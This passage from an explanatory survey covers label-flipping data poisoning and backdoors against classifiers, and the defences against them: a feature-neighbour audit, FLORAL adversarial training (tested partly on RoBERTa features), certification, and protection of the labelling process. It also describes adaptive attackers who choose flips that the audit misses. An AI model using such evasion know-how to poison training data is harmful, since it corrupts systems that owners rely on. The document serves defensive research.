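| Truck to deer, audit | 2,981 | 92.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Dog to cat, audit | 2,728 | 91.9 | 24.3 |

The audit was less effective for dogs and cats, probably because the two classes overlap. For 265 dog photographs, at least half the nearest neighbours were cats, so the neighbour check would not flag those dogs if they were relabelled as cats. No truck had that many deer among its nearest neighbours. In two other attacks where some images overlapped, the backdoor also kept about a quarter of its success after the audit. Truck to deer was the only attack without overlap, so it is weak evidence that the audit always works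 when classes don't overlap.

Retraining also showed that a better detection score doesn't guarantee a safer model. For the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, a standard tool for finding label errors, scored slightly higher than the audit on the ranking measure. But when both deleted the same number of images, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time after Confident Learning and 26% after the audit. The ranking measure covers all 50,000 images, but each method deletes only the few thousand it ranks most suspicious.

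An attacker who knew about the audit could choose flips that it mostly missed. It found only 1.4% of them, while the simpler neighbour check found 58.5%. But hiding from the audit made the backdoor much weaker. In a test of such attackers, deleting 5% of the data lowered the success rate by only 4 or 5 points, to between 14% and 24%, so the rate must have been below 30% even without a defence. An attacker who ignored the audit succeeded 95% of the time. A more sophisticated attacker might be able to hide from the audit without weakening the backdoor as much.

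The audit is fairly quick, as computing the DINOv2 features took about 8% as long as training the network. But Dey and Islam tested it only on CIFAR-10, and DINOv2 was trained on web images that resemble these photographs. They didn't test it against attacks that raise the overall error.

The owner of a spam filter could try features from a language model that wasn't trained on the suspect labels. An intrusion detector would need a model that separates hostile from harmless traffic without labels, which may be hard when an attack imitates normal use. Better features can't help a stock predictor much, because past prices contain so little information about the label.

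### Training with simulated attacks

Adversarial training leaves the suspicious examples in the data and tries to make the model less sensitive to them. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a version for SVMs called FLORAL. In each round, a simulated attacker finds the examples with the most influence on the boundary, measured by their α values, and flips the labels of a random half of them. The SVM then takes one training step on the altered labels. Over hundreds of rounds, it learns a boundary that depends less on any single label.

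The researchers compared FLORAL with several other defences, including the neighbour repair. The Moon dataset consists of artificial points in two curved classes. The features for film reviews came from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean test labels at the end of training.

| Data | Labels changed | SVM, no defence | SVM, neighbour repair | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
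| Moon | 0% | 96.8 | 88.1 | 96.6 |
| Moon | 10% | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| Moon | 20% | 77.1 | 77.1 | 86.5 |
| Moon | 25% | 71.7 | 72.1 | 76.8 |
| Film reviews | 0% | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Film reviews | 25% | 88.9 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
| Film reviews | 40% | 85.8 | 70.6 | 86.4 |

FLORAL gained 9 points on the artificial data at the 20% budget, but on the film reviews it never gained more than 1 point over an undefended SVM. With 40% of the review labels wrong, FLORAL reached 86.4% and RoBERTa 77.2%. Most of that difference came from replacing the network's own classifier with an SVM. The researchers had also chosen which labels to flip by their influence on RoBERTa, so the attack did not target the SVM.

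The neighbour repair did badly in this comparison, even though the researchers had adjusted its settings to the amount of contamination, which a real owner wouldn't know. With 40% of the review labels changed, accuracy was 15 points lower with the repair than without it. The wrong labels may have formed a majority in parts of the data, as in the example with emails A to D.

The researchers also tested FLORAL on handwritten digits. On both Moon and the digits, they tested it against label flips chosen by ALFA and by Paudice and colleagues' attack. FLORAL outperformed the other defences in these tests too, but the researchers caution that its effectiveness may vary with the attack. The difference between the results on Moon and the film reviews shows that its effectiveness also varies with the data.

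### What a certificate guarantees

Experiments can show only that a defence withstood the attacks someone tried. A certificate proves that changing up to r labels, whichever they are, would not alter a particular prediction. So if someone has already changed no more than r labels, the original labels would have produced the same certified prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, since even a model trained on clean labels makes mistakes.

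In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) developed the first exact certificates of this kind for neural networks. Training a very wide network is equivalent to training a certain SVM, which let them combine the two levels of the attacker's problem into one that standard software can solve exactly. The computing time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so the method is practical for at most a few hundred labels.

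They tested it on networks that classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. Most of the datasets had only 10 labelled examples per class, so with two classes a 5% budget meant changing one label. On one citation dataset, a standard graph network was guaranteed to keep 86% of its predictions after any single label change, 56% after any two and 47% after any three.

These figures assume that the attacker must choose one set of label flips for all the test predictions, as in an availability attack. An attacker who wants to change just one prediction can choose the flips for that purpose. None of the networks' predictions were certified against four flips chosen this way, so such an attacker might be able to change any one of them. But no single set of four flips could change more than about 60% of the predictions of the networks compared. The most robust network design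 differed between datasets, so a certificate for one application is a poor guide to which model to use in another.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues extended certification to much larger datasets. Besides the strongly regularised model described earlier, they studied a defence that divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote. Each label belongs to only one part, so one flip can change at most one vote. If 600 models vote "cat" and 200 vote "dog", the attacker has to switch about 200 votes to change the result, which takes at least about 200 flips. Counting how many flips each model can withstand improves this guarantee.

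With the training data split into ten parts, half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images were certified against at least 219 label flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. On handwritten digits, the figures were 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. With more parts, an attacker has to change more votes, but each model trains on less data and is easier to mislead. These guarantees, too, are exact only for infinitely wide networks.

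The 219 flips are 0.44% of the CIFAR-10 labels, while most of the attack experiments changed 10–30%. The certificates are therefore useful against someone who can change a few hundred labels, but not against a supplier who controls a tenth of the dataset. The proofs apply to any kind of features, but the number of flips they cover depends on how clearly the training data favour one answer, and would probably be very small for share prices. The proofs also cover only changed labels, so they would not protect a spam filter from newly inserted emails, as in the dictionary attack.

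### Protecting the labelling process

An owner can also make labels harder to change. This defence depends on where the labels come from, not on how the features are distributed.

| Domain | Recompute from a trusted record | Collect several labels | Limit each contributor | Keep a small verified test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | Not feasible, as no record shows whether a user wanted a message | Feasible for mass mailings, which attract many votes at no extra cost; staff review is expensive | Feasible and cheap, though it discards some honest reports | Feasible; staff must read mail and keep replacing old examples |
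| Intrusion detection | Feasible for staged attacks with a schedule, but not for ordinary traffic | Feasible for a small sample; takes skilled analysts' time | Feasible in federated training, but weak with few participants | Feasible; someone must find or stage rare attacks |
| Object classification | Rarely feasible, as someone usually has to look at the image | Feasible; three labels per image cost three times as much | Feasible with many crowd workers, but not with one teacher model | Feasible; takes some hours of careful labelling |
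| Stock prediction | Feasible and cheap; needs a second price source and a little computing time | Unnecessary if the owner recomputes the labels | Of little use with one price supplier; more suppliers cost more | Labels are cheap, but independent outcomes are scarce |

Recomputing labels is the strongest of these measures, but only stock prediction routinely allows it.

Collecting several labels for each example and taking the majority reduces the share of final labels an attacker controls. Suppose an attacker controls 10% of crowd workers, and three workers chosen at random label each image. The attacker then has a majority on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the images, instead of 10%. This works only if the attacker can't influence who labels what. According to Xiao and colleagues, PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, may ask users to confirm its decisions and then learn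 from their answers. If the person who submitted a file also confirms the decision, the confirmation isn't an independent check.

Limiting how many labels each contributor can supply works best for spam filters, where honest users vastly outnumber any one spammer. But the limit applies to accounts rather than people. At ten labels each, the 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts at the webmail provider described earlier could still supply 11 million labels, about 1% of a training set of a billion. The provider would also have to detect the compromised accounts.

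*AntiFLipper* (2025) describes a defence for federated training in which the server compares each participant's reported accuracy with the accuracy expected from its mix of labels. In a test on CIFAR-10 where 40% of participants flipped all their labels, the method identified every attacker with no false alarms. Average accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 69.2% for the best alternative. Detection was less reliable when attackers falsified their reports and the participants had very different mixes of labels. Organisations that share an intrusion detector are likely to have different mixes too, because they face different attacks.

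A verified test set can reveal the damage from contamination before the owner starts using a model, though it can't prevent the contamination. If a classifier normally has 5% error, 400 verified examples are enough to notice a rise to 10%, since chance would rarely move the measured error by more than about 3 points. Verifying that many examples is affordable for email and photographs. As with intrusion detectors, the test set wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

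Random samples are much less useful for rare attacks. In Zaro's version of CICIDS2017, a random sample of 10,000 flows would probably contain no web attacks. The operator would need to collect examples of each kind of attack separately.

Stock prediction has a different problem: its labels take almost no effort to verify, but a test needs a very large number of them. Reliably distinguishing 53% accuracy from guessing takes about 1,100 independent outcomes, which at a 14-day horizon is roughly 60 years of prices for one share. Testing on many shares would help, but less than their number suggests, because share prices tend to move together.

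An owner who can verify only some of the training labels should start with those that training will use most often, such as those on the small store of old flows that Ariffin and colleagues' detector reused at every update.
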